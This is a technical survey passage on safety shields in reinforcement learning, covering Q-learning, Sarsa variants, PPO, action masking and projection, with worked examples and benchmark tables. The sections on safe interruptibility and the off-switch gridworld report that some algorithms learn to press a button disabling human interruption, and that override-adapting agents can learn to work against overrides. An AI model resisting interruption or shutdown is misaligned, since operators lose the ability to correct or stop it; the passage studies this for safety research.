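Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Neither turn gives an immediate reward, and γ = 0.9. Turning left leads to a route worth 5. Turning right leads to a junction with a shortcut worth 10, but nine times in ten a supervisor overrides the shortcut and makes the robot wait, which is worth 2. Q-learning values the right turn at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the left turn at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot turns right. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same values once its policy always picks the action with the highest estimate. But the right turn earns only 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) = 2.52 on average. Empirical Sarsa learns this lower value, so the robot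 turns left.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimal values of the unshielded environment if the step sizes are suitable and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also gradually shifts from exploring to always picking the action with the highest estimated value.

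Empirical Sarsa converges under the same conditions if its objective has a solution, but sometimes no solution exists. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, an override occurs only when the policy chooses one particular action with probability 1. That action looks best until the policy always chooses it, and then the override makes it look worse than another action. An ordinary shield's overrides do not depend on the policy's probabilities in this way.

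All these results assume that the algorithm records executed actions. If it records the agent's proposed actions instead, Q-learning adapts to the shield, because the shield is then part of the environment it learns in. Langlois and Everitt point out that this requires the executed action to depend only on the state and the action the policy chooses in that state, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

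### Safe interruptibility

The idea of a learner that ignores overrides goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which is mainly about human operators, not automatic shields. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns 0. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The operator wanted to protect the robot from the rain but has also changed its task.

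Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. When the operator signals an interruption, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy becomes optimal for the task without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy.

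"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't stop it from learning the policy that would be optimal without them, and that standard Sarsa is not. In the counterexample for Sarsa, which uses a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the agent has two options. It can earn 0.9 at every step in a state where it is never interrupted, for a discounted total of 1.8, or earn 1 at every step by passing through a second state, for a total of 2. But if interruptions in the second state force a zero-reward action at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns values that include the effect of interruptions, so it learns to prefer the first option.

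Sarsa avoids this problem if its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the executed one. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa, and it uses the same update as Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt's analysis suggests that evolution strategies, which are one such method, would need some change to be safely interruptible, because they optimise the return with interruptions included.

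### Actions that the shield never allows

Under these theorems, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the unshielded optimum only if the agent keeps executing every action in every state. A strict shield prevents this by overriding every unsafe action, including those proposed by random exploration.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by letting some interruptions fail. In one schedule that they prove sufficient, an interruption at the nth visit to a state fails with probability c/√n, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 200 interruptions would fail in the first 10,000 visits. This many failures may be acceptable if the risk is that a robot gets wet, but not if a car is heading towards a wall.

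Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, proposes a way to keep every action available at some point in training. The supervisor blocks or allows an action based on how the agent reached the current state. If a rule forbids two right turns in a row, for example, the agent can still turn right in the same state after arriving by a different route. Chen gives an exact condition for when this preserves the unconstrained optimum, but checking it requires a known, deterministic environment. The method suits rules about sequences of actions, but it does not help when an action is unsafe in a state regardless of how the agent got there, which is the usual case for a safety shield.

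If a learner records executed actions, whether it adapts to the shield depends on how it estimates actions it has never tried. Suppose the agent in the speed example keeps a table for speeds 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with every entry starting at 0. With the shield on, the first three entries converge to −2.25, −1 and −0.25. The entries for 1.5 and 2 stay at 0, the highest value in the table, so the agent keeps proposing unsafe speeds. If every entry had started at −10, the agent would have settled on speed 1.

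Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, observed such untouched entries in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a 16-square grid with holes in the ice. They collected experience with a policy meant to avoid the holes, and the estimates for unsafe moves stayed at their initial value of zero. This does little harm in FrozenLake, where rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value. In a task with negative rewards, as in the speed example, estimates left at zero can make the unsafe actions look best.

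A neural network has a similar problem, because it extrapolates from the actions it has seen. Lim and colleagues reduce the resulting overestimates by changing the Q-learning target to

r + γλ ln Σ β(a′ | s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all actions a′, and β is the policy that collected the safe data, mixed with a small probability of every other action. This is a softened maximum that gives little weight to actions the safe policy rarely takes. Suppose a familiar action has an estimate of 1 and a β of 0.99, while an untried one has an inflated estimate of 3 and a β of 0.01. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1, the softened one is about 1.06, but with λ = 0.1 it is about 2.54, so the protection depends on the choice of λ.

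The missing data also change what an agent learns when it ignores the shield. If a crash in the speed example carries a penalty of 100, Q-learning without a shield would eventually settle on speed 1. With the shield, the data contain no crashes, so the agent with the fitted curve keeps proposing 1.5. In the theorem, a learner that ignores the shield ends up with a policy that would do well without one, but with a strict shield the same algorithm may learn nothing about the danger.

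Recording the agent's proposed actions avoids this difficulty. The shield makes every proposal safe to try, so the agent can try each one as often as the convergence proof requires.

### The off switch and the whisky

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built two small tests in which an agent moves around a grid to reach a goal worth 50. In the off-switch environment, the direct path crosses a square where an interruption holds the agent in place for the rest of the episode half the time. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that does not use the button.

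In the other environment, the agent passes a flask of whisky. Drinking it earns a reward of 5, but afterwards 90 percent of the agent's moves are random, so the agent takes much longer to reach the goal. Here the agent should avoid the whisky, and to do so it must account for how drinking would change its later actions.

Leike and colleagues tested A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, training each for a million steps. Langlois and Everitt later tested simpler algorithms on modified versions of both environments, with at least ten runs each.

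| Algorithm | Tested by | Disables the interruption | Drinks the whisky | Adapts to modified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Leike and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Rainbow | Leike and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Rainbow with Sarsa updates | Leike and colleagues | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Q-learning | Langlois and Everitt | No | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | No | Yes | No |
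| Empirical Sarsa | Langlois and Everitt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | Langlois and Everitt | Yes | No | Yes |

No algorithm tested on both tasks behaved as intended in both. Those that didn't try to prevent the interruption also drank the whisky. The results match the theory, though virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests. It fluctuated between strategies in individual off-switch runs, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

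Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores the shield's changes to its actions. Whether an agent adapts depends on which actions its algorithm uses in the update.

Two implementation details changed what Rainbow learned. It ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed their code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before estimating the rest. With this feature on and set to three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the summed rewards already reflected the random moves. An engineer who adds a shield to an existing Q-learning program may therefore unintentionally get an agent that partly adapts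 to the shield.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that a designer could get the intended behaviour in both environments by having the algorithm record the executed action when an interruption changes the agent's action, and the proposed action when the whisky changes it.

### Planning around overrides

An agent that ignores overrides has no incentive to avoid them, which is useful when a person needs to be able to step in. An agent that adapts to overrides can learn to work against them if this raises its return. However, an agent that ignores overrides may pursue a reward that the shield prevents it from reaching.

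*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) gives an example of how learning without the safety constraint can lower an agent's return. The route with the highest return, 3, passes through an unsafe state. An agent that learns without the constraint sets off along this route. When a safety check blocks the unsafe step, the only alternative earns 1, whereas a different choice at the start would have earned 2.

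The proposed remedy is to restrict the maximum in the Q-learning target to safe actions:

r + γ max over safe a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The low value of the blocked route then spreads back to the starting state, and the agent chooses the route worth 2. To do this, the agent has to anticipate that its later choices will be limited, as well as choose the best safe action at each step. The rule never uses the estimates for unsafe actions, so the agent does not need to have tried them. However, the algorithm needs the safe action set for every next state it learns from.

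An agent should also plan for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that an operator switches off every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist this, but it should prepare for it, for instance by not leaving a task half done. They suggest that preparing for interruptions may require a completely different solution from safe interruptibility.

Adapting is usually the better choice when the shield is permanent. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) compared two ways to adapt in continuous control in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, both using SAC with a safety filter based on control barrier functions. One critic learned the value of the actions the actor proposed. The other learned the value of the actions executed, and passed each next action through the filter before computing its target, much like empirical Sarsa. With this second critic, the actor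 still chose proposals by their estimated value, so whenever the filter intervened, the actor had relied on an estimate for an action outside the critic's training data.

The two critics gave the same results on seven of eight simulated tasks. On the eighth, in which a cart has to balance a pole while following a moving target, one of five runs with the executed-action critic stalled, while none with the proposal critic did. The stalled run's return was 31, compared with an average of 136 for the proposal critic, and it broke a protected constraint in 92 percent of its test episodes.

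One failure in 40 runs is weak evidence about how often this happens. Both versions also included an intervention penalty, which may have hidden other differences between them. Training speed is a stronger practical reason to record proposals, because running the filter for every target action made training about six times slower.

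## What data the agent receives and which action gets the credit

A shield changes the data the agent learns from, because it affects which states the agent visits and how long each episode lasts. The update also depends on whether the data records the action the agent proposed or the one that was executed. In policy gradient methods such as PPO, crediting the wrong action produces a wrong gradient.

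### Longer episodes and faster learning

In most simulated tasks, a crash ends the episode. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to reach a goal and, during early exploration, has a 10 percent chance of crashing at each step. It survives all 20 steps in only about 12 percent of episodes (0.9²⁰). With a shield, every episode can last that long, so the agent has about eight times as many chances to find the goal. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields save the most data when rewards are sparse, as in this example.

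Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compared shielded and unshielded training in two small grid worlds. Both come from MiniGridSafe, which they built by adding hazards to MiniGrid, a popular set of test environments. The shielded agents used a version of PPO that accepts a mask, and the unshielded ones used ordinary PPO. Each result is an average over five runs.

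In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. On slippery tiles, it slides north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tile's tilt. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tested two probabilistic shields, with risk limits of 1 percent and 0.1 percent per action. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

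In the other world, an adversary patrols the grid. The agent loses 1 if the adversary catches it and 0.01 for every step. The shield allowed no risk, even if the adversary abandoned its patrol and gave chase. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary effectively, and its reward stayed low.

These conditions favour the shield, because MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model directly from the grid world's definition, which makes the model exact, and because avoiding the hazard is the hardest part of the task. An unshielded agent can also catch up if it trains for long enough. Könighofer and colleagues ran a similar test in which a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and received about as much reward as the shielded one, which had converged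 in a fraction of the time.

The size of the benefit depends on the task. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, Q-learning and Sarsa both found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface and did not change the learning curve. Most of the score comes from fighting and rescuing divers, and the shield made neither easier.

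A shield can also be too strict to help. In a second drone test by Könighofer and colleagues, wind pushed the drone off course with probability 0.05, and the shields limited the risk of a collision within 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5 percent. The agents behind the 3 and 5 percent shields learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one behind the zero-risk shield. They flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. The unshielded agent learned to take the narrowest and riskiest gap, while the zero-risk shield forced a long detour around the buildings.

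### Missing examples of harm

When a shield prevents every failure, the agent also gets no data about failures. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an unshielded agent may learn more about how its environment works because it tries unsafe actions. The missing data matters most for agents that learn a model of the environment.

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, studied one such agent, Dreamer, which learns to predict what will happen next and then trains its policy on imagined episodes. They placed it in a grid world that it observed as images, where it had to reach targets and avoid red squares. They compared an unshielded Dreamer with two shielded ones. One shield used the simulator's own program to look ahead. The other, which they call a latent shield, used the model that Dreamer was learning.

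| Shield | Test reward, fixed layout | Test reward, changing layouts | Training violations, fixed | Training violations, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,148 | 6,825 | 2,306 | 15,309 |
| Simulator-based | 12,468 | 1,938 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent | 15,067 | 8,084 | 1,262 | 14,018 |

The agent with the simulator-based shield never entered a red square, but it earned the least reward, especially when the layout changed from episode to episode. He and colleagues also had each agent's model predict the images that would follow from the same ten actions, and the model of the agent with the latent shield was the most accurate. They suggest that the agent with the simulator-based shield had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never been in one. This is plausible, but they judged the predictions by eye, and rewards varied widely among the five agents with the simulator-based shield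 when the layout changed.

The latent shield cannot work without examples of harm. It simulates 20 short continuations of a proposed action and overrides the action if too many contain a state it predicts is unsafe. These predictions are unreliable at the start of training. If the shield labeled every state unsafe, it would block the exploration that could correct the mistake.

He and colleagues therefore introduced the shield gradually. In the grid world, it was off for the first 10 episodes, on in every third episode until episode 20, on in every second episode until episode 30, and always on after that. They compared agents with and without this schedule over the first 100 episodes in the fixed layout, using five training runs. The agents with the schedule consistently received more reward.

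The comparison covers only early training and measures only reward, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the unshielded episodes caused. The reason for the schedule also applies mainly to shields that are still learning. An engineer who already has a correct model would gain less from switching the shield off, and on a real machine, the damage from collecting the missing examples may outweigh their value.

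### How the replacement rule shapes the data

Shields also change how often the agent experiences each safe action. In the speed example, suppose the agent proposes speeds spread evenly between 0 and 2, so that half of them are unsafe. In half of all steps, a projecting shield then executes a speed of exactly 1, while a shield that stops the vehicle executes 0. A shield that picks a random safe speed spreads the executed speeds evenly between 0 and 1.

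Krasowski and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. Projection makes the agent explore the boundary of the safe action set far more than the interior, which is useful if the best safe action lies on the boundary. Random replacement explores the whole set evenly, but the agent has a harder time exploiting what it has learned because each unsafe action it proposes is replaced with a random one.

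### Options after an override

Suppose the agent proposes a speed of 1.7, and a shield with random replacement executes 0.4. The reward is −(0.4 − 1.5)² = −1.21. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to store this experience:

- **The proposal:** speed 1.7 earned −1.21.
- **The proposal with an intervention penalty:** speed 1.7 earned −1.21 minus the penalty.
- **The executed action:** speed 0.4 earned −1.21.
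- **Both:** speed 0.4 earned −1.21, and speed 1.7 earned −1.21 minus the penalty.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the agent always gets an update for the executed action. If the shield replaces an unsafe proposal, the agent also gets an update for the proposal, with either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action. If the agent ranks several actions, it can get this extra update for every unsafe action in the ranking. When it ranks three actions and all are unsafe, a single step provides four updates, three for the ranked actions and one for the executed action.

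They tested this with Q-learning in a grid world where the agent had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path, while agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse ones. But with ranking, the reward for an unsafe action depends on which safe action comes next in the order, so the unsafe action's estimated value can change whenever the agent reorders its preferences.

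Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action, because an override otherwise disrupts the association between an action and its reward. This is reasonable for off-policy methods such as DQN, TD3 and SAC, although an agent that learns this way may ignore the shield. For on-policy methods, it biases the gradient.

### Why the executed action biases a policy gradient

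Consider a single decision. Let R(a) be the expected reward for proposing action a, including whatever the shield does with it. The policy's expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), and its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) R(a) = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) R(a),

because ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling an action, observing the reward and multiplying it by ∇log π(a). In practice it first subtracts the average reward, which gives the advantage A(a). This leaves the gradient unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1, so Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = 0.

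If the algorithm stores the executed action b instead, the average becomes

Σ p(b) ∇log π(b) A(b),

where p(b) is the probability that the shield lets b through or substitutes it. This is generally not the gradient of J, because the actions no longer come from the distribution π that appears in the formula.

For example, a policy might accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. Accelerating is unsafe, so the shield brakes instead. Coasting earns 1 and braking earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The advantage is 0.7 for coasting and −0.3 for braking.

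Assume also that the policy is a softmax, the usual choice for a finite set of actions. It gives each action a score z and makes the action's probability proportional to e^z. The average updates to the scores, before multiplying by the step size, are then as follows.

| Action | Storing the proposal | Storing the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −0.15 | 0 |
| Coast | +0.21 | +0.21 |
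| Brake | −0.06 | −0.21 |

The car brakes 70 percent of the time, mostly because the agent proposed to accelerate and the shield overrode it. If the algorithm stores executed actions, it lowers the score for braking and leaves the score for accelerating unchanged. The agent would still learn to coast, because the score for coasting rises whether the algorithm stores proposed or executed actions.

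With continuous actions, the agent may never recover. Suppose the policy in the speed example proposes speeds just above and below 1, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals with random safe speeds. Proposals just below 1 earn a reward of around −0.3, while those above 1 earn −1.08 on average. An algorithm that stores proposals therefore learns to propose lower speeds, within the safe range.

When an algorithm stores the executed speeds, faster speeds always earn more in its data, so it raises the speeds it proposes. The shield then replaces nearly all of these proposals with random speeds. Faster speeds still earn more in the new data, so the algorithm raises its proposals further, while the agent continues to earn about −1.08. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy but does not correct the direction of the updates.

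An algorithm can store executed actions without bias if it also uses their true probabilities. In the driving example, the car brakes with probability π(accelerate) + π(brake) = 0.7, so the update for braking should use the gradient of the logarithm of that sum. Krasowski and colleagues report a related argument by Gros and colleagues that policy gradient methods need to include the projection in the gradient for learning to be stable. The correct probabilities are easy to compute with masking.

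### What a masked policy learns about blocked actions

A masked softmax policy gives an allowed action a the probability

π(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ e^(z_b),

where the sum runs only over the allowed actions b. A blocked action has probability zero. The logarithm of π(a) is z_a − log Σ e^(z_b), and its derivatives with respect to the scores are

- 1 − π(a) for the score of the chosen action,
- −π(k) for the score of any other allowed action k,
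- 0 for the score of a blocked action, which does not appear in the formula.

The policy samples from these same probabilities, so the gradient is unbiased. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by treating the mask as a differentiable function of the state. But no reward the agent receives in this state changes the blocked action's score, so masking keeps the agent from taking the action without teaching it that the action is bad.

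Suppose a state has three actions that all start with a score of 0, and the shield blocks the third. The agent at first chooses each of the other two with probability 0.5. The derivatives for the allowed actions always sum to zero, so when one score rises, the other falls by the same amount. If the first action is better, training might bring their scores to 2 and −2, while the blocked action's score stays at 0.

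| Action | Score | Probability with the mask | Probability without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better allowed action | 2 | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Worse allowed action | −2 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Blocked action | 0 | 0% | 11.7% |

Without the mask, the agent would choose the blocked action about 12 percent of the time, over seven times as often as the allowed action it has learned to avoid. This probability depends only on how strongly the agent prefers one allowed action over the other, not on how dangerous the blocked action is. If the two allowed actions were equally good, their scores would stay near 0, and without the mask the agent would choose the blocked action about a third of the time.

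This calculation treats each state separately, as if the scores were stored in a table. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so training in one state also changes the scores in others. Suppose the shield blocks accelerating near a wall, but accelerating earns high rewards on an open road. Training on the open road could also raise the score for accelerating near the wall from 0 to 2. If the other two scores there stayed at 2 and −2, the agent would accelerate towards the wall about half the time without the mask. If accelerating were usually a poor choice elsewhere and its score near the wall fell to −2, the probability would be under 2 percent. A network can therefore learn to avoid a blocked action, but only from that action's effects in states where the shield allows it.

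In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully without it. However, the mask blocked invalid actions in a game, and an invalid move usually does far less harm than an unsafe one. In the same paper, masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew, whereas agents that instead received a negative reward for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first positive reward.

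Masking continuous actions requires more care about what to store. If Krasowski and colleagues' scaling method shrinks a steering range of ±30 degrees to ±10, a proposal of 15 degrees becomes 5. If the algorithm then stores 5 as the agent's action and learns that it worked well, the agent will propose 5 next time, and the mask will shrink that to less than 2 degrees. Krasowski and colleagues therefore store the agent's original action when they use this kind of mask.

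### A benchmark of shields and stored actions

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on two simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone, which could move in two dimensions, at a fixed point. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. They ran every combination with ten random seeds and used the same set of safe states for all shields. No shielded agent broke a safety constraint.

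The differences were clearer in the drone task. The table shows the average reward in test episodes after training with a shield that used random replacement. Values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Proposal | Proposal with penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
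| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

For the three off-policy algorithms, the choice of which action to store hardly mattered. For PPO, storing executed actions gave the worst results, as expected from the gradient formula. The shield overrode discrete PPO on 82 percent of steps when it stored executed actions, compared with 2 percent when it stored proposals. For continuous PPO, the figures were 86 and 23 percent. The agents trained on executed actions had learned to depend on the shield at most steps, much like the agent in the speed example that keeps raising its proposals.

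The pendulum is a more extreme case. Most combinations scored about −0.1 or better, but continuous PPO behind a projecting shield scored −1.14 when it stored executed actions, compared with −0.06 when it stored proposed actions.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the drone's training curves that storing executed actions helps under projection and hurts under replacement. They suggest that replacement changes the action more, which makes the executed action less likely under the agent's own policy. The test results for projection only partly support this conclusion. Storing executed actions improved the scores of TD3 (from −0.25 to −0.21), SAC (from −0.20 to −0.19) and DQN (from −0.09 to −0.06), but lowered those of continuous PPO (from −0.31 to −0.44) and discrete PPO (from −0.34 to −0.44). The type of algorithm therefore seems to matter more than the type of shield. This fits the advice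 of Krasowski and colleagues to store executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. Their first recommendation is to store the proposal with a penalty, which performed best on average.

They also found that replacement worked better than projection or masking on average. When the algorithms stored proposals without a penalty, the mean test reward across all five was −0.18 with random replacement and −0.24 with projection. But no type of shield was best for every algorithm. Continuous PPO did best with a fallback action (−0.27) and worst with masking (−0.43), while TD3 did best with masking (−0.16). Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

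Projection also led to many more overrides. With SAC, the projecting shield overrode the agent at 52 percent of steps, compared with 5 percent for random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection often leaves the system with few safe actions at the next step. In the braking car example, when the shield replaces coasting with the mildest safe braking, about 3.8 m/s², the car has exactly enough distance left to stop. Only full braking is safe after that, so the shield overrides almost anything the agent proposes.

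This ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In the two tasks above, the best place to be is a resting point inside the safe set, so the agent gains nothing by staying near the boundary. Random replacement tends to move the system away from the boundary, which helps here but would hurt in a task like the speed example, where the best safe action lies on the boundary. Krasowski and colleagues also cite Ceusters and colleagues (2023), who found that fallback actions led to better performance than random ones in energy management, and Brosowsky and colleagues (2021), who found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in cruise control.

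A more recent experiment also found PPO harder to train behind a shield. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum while acting as rarely as possible. At each decision, the agent chose a control input and how long to hold it. If a prediction showed the pendulum tilting too far, the shield switched to a backup controller with the shortest holding time. DQN learned to wait an average of 0.397 seconds between decisions and SAC 0.379, but the best PPO agent waited only about 0.09. Across all reward settings, PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the shield.

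The cause may differ from the one in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Haroon and colleagues subtracted 100 from the reward for each override and 1,000 for a failed episode. They argue that off-policy algorithms learn more easily from such rare, large penalties because they can replay the same event many times. A PPO agent has to trigger the shield again to get another example.

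## Why gradients vanish when actions are projected

In the speed example, the reward under projection is flat for all proposals above 1, so a gradient method has no direction to follow there. When actions have more than one dimension, an agent that proposes unsafe actions usually loses only part of its gradient, and how much depends on the shape of the safe action set. The effect on learning also depends on whether the algorithm treats the shield as part of the environment or the policy.

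### Action aliasing

When the agent proposes an action u, projection executes the closest safe action, x. There is exactly one such action if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) consider convexity a mild assumption because engineers commonly approximate safe sets with convex shapes anyway.

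Suppose an action has two parts, such as the thrusts of two motors, and the only constraint is that the first part, u₁, is at most 1. The shield turns the proposals (1.2, 0.9), (1.8, 0.9) and (50, 0.9) all into (1, 0.9), because they lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary and (1, 0.9) is the closest safe action to every unsafe point on that line. Mapping different proposals to the same safe action is called action aliasing. The shield leaves the second part of the action unchanged, so (1.8, 0.4) becomes (1, 0.4).

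Projection maps more proposals to the same action at a corner. If the second thrust also has a limit, u₂ ≤ 1, every proposal with both thrusts above 1 becomes (1, 1), whether it is (1.1, 7) or (1.8, 1.4).

Aliased proposals have the same reward and the same probabilities for the next state. Markgraf and colleagues prove that they therefore have the same action value and the same advantage.

### Two places for the shield

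DDPG and its successor TD3 use a deterministic policy μ, which outputs a single action for each state. They train a critic Q and then change the policy's weights θ so that the output moves uphill on the critic. The gradient is the average over states of

∇θ μ(s) ∇ᵤ Q(s, u), evaluated at u = μ(s).

The first factor describes how the weights change the action, and the second how the action changes the value.

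If the shield is part of the environment, this formula doesn't change, and the critic learns the values of proposed actions. A perfect critic then gives the same value to all proposals that the shield projects to the same action, so its slope is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

The alternative is to make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns the values of executed actions, and the chain rule adds a factor:

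∇θ μ(s) J ∇ₓ Q(s, x), evaluated at the executed action x.

J is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix that gives the change in each part of the executed action for a small change in each part of the proposal. For a safe proposal, J is the identity matrix and has no effect. With the constraint u₁ ≤ 1 and a proposal beyond it, the executed action is (1, u₂), so

J = diag(0, 1).

The matrix J has lost rank, so the executed action can change in only one direction instead of two. At the corner, where both constraints are active, J is zero.

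Suppose an agent makes a single decision with the reward −(x₁ − 0.5)² − (x₂ − 0.5)². The best action is (0.5, 0.5), which is well inside the safe set and earns 0. The agent currently proposes (1.8, 0.9), and its critic predicts the reward exactly.

- With the shield in the environment, the critic's slope at the proposal is (0, −0.8).
- With the shield in the policy, the critic's slope at the executed action (1, 0.9) is (−1, −0.8). This does indicate that a smaller first part would be better, but multiplying by J removes it and leaves (0, −0.8).

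In both designs the agent lowers u₂ to 0.5 and never changes u₁. It ends up executing (1, 0.5) and earning −0.25. If the second constraint is also present and the agent starts at (1.8, 1.4), the gradient is zero in both directions, so the agent stays at the corner with a reward of −0.5.

Aliasing is harmless, however, when the agent doesn't need the missing direction. If the reward peaked at x₁ = 1.5 instead of 0.5, the best safe action would be (1, 0.5), the action the agent ends up executing.

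Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both cases with simulated tasks. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random actions, and then updated a single proposed action for 50 gradient steps. In a quadrotor task whose best action was safe, neither design reached that action. In a navigation task, the best safe action lay on the boundary of the safe set. The environment design's proposal settled outside the set at a point that projects onto that action, so aliasing did no harm. In the policy design, the action got stuck at a corner of the set.

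### Slanted and curved boundaries

Gros and colleagues derived the Jacobian for general constraints. For flat boundaries, it is

J = N Nᵀ,

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors pointing along the active boundary. For the constraint u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, the boundary runs in the direction (1, −1)/√2, which gives a matrix with ½ on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere. If the critic's slope is (3, 1), the product is (1, −1). The agent can trade one thrust against the other, but it gets no signal about whether to reduce both.

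When the boundary is curved, the gradient also depends on how far the proposed action lies outside the safe set. Suppose the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposed action lies at distance 4 from the centre. A small sideways change in the proposed action moves the executed action only a quarter as far, so the gradient along the boundary shrinks to a quarter. The general formula of Gros and colleagues includes this effect through the curvature of the constraint.

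They recommend including the Jacobian in the update because leaving it out generally gives a biased gradient. In the two-motor example, however, the unbiased gradient traps the agent. Without the Jacobian, the update would be (−1, −0.8), which moves the proposal back into the safe set and on to the best action. Leaving out the Jacobian fails when the reward peaks at x₁ = 1.5, because the slope at the boundary is then +1 however far out the proposal is, so the agent keeps raising u₁ without changing the action it executes.

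### Random proposals

Unlike a deterministic policy, a stochastic policy can still learn from the reward when its mean action is unsafe, because some of its random proposals may fall inside the safe set. Suppose the first thrust in the example follows a normal distribution with mean 1.8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 5.5 percent of proposals fall below 1. These earn more reward than the others, so training lowers the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 fall below 1. An agent that reduces its exploration while its proposals are unsafe may therefore never learn to propose safe actions.

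Projection also creates a technical difficulty for stochastic policies. The executed actions pile up on the boundary, where they have no ordinary probability density, so the usual formula for the gradient of log π does not apply to them. Gros and colleagues prove that an algorithm can avoid the problem by using the proposal u in one factor and the executed action x in the other:

∇J(θ) = E[∇θ log π(u | s) A(s, x)],

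where J(θ) is the expected return. Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation, for which a density does exist. The correction for the change of variables doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient, and the formula remains valid as the approximation approaches the true projection. An algorithm that stores proposals together with the rewards they led to follows this formula automatically.

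### Same optimum, different updates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal values. The designs differ only in whether the shield counts as part of the agent or the environment, so the same network gets the same return in both.

As with Oh and colleagues' theorem, this does not guarantee that an algorithm reaches the optimum. For some algorithms, though, the choice of design makes no difference at all. A2C trains a critic that estimates only the value of states, V(s), and often calculates the advantage from the errors

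δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

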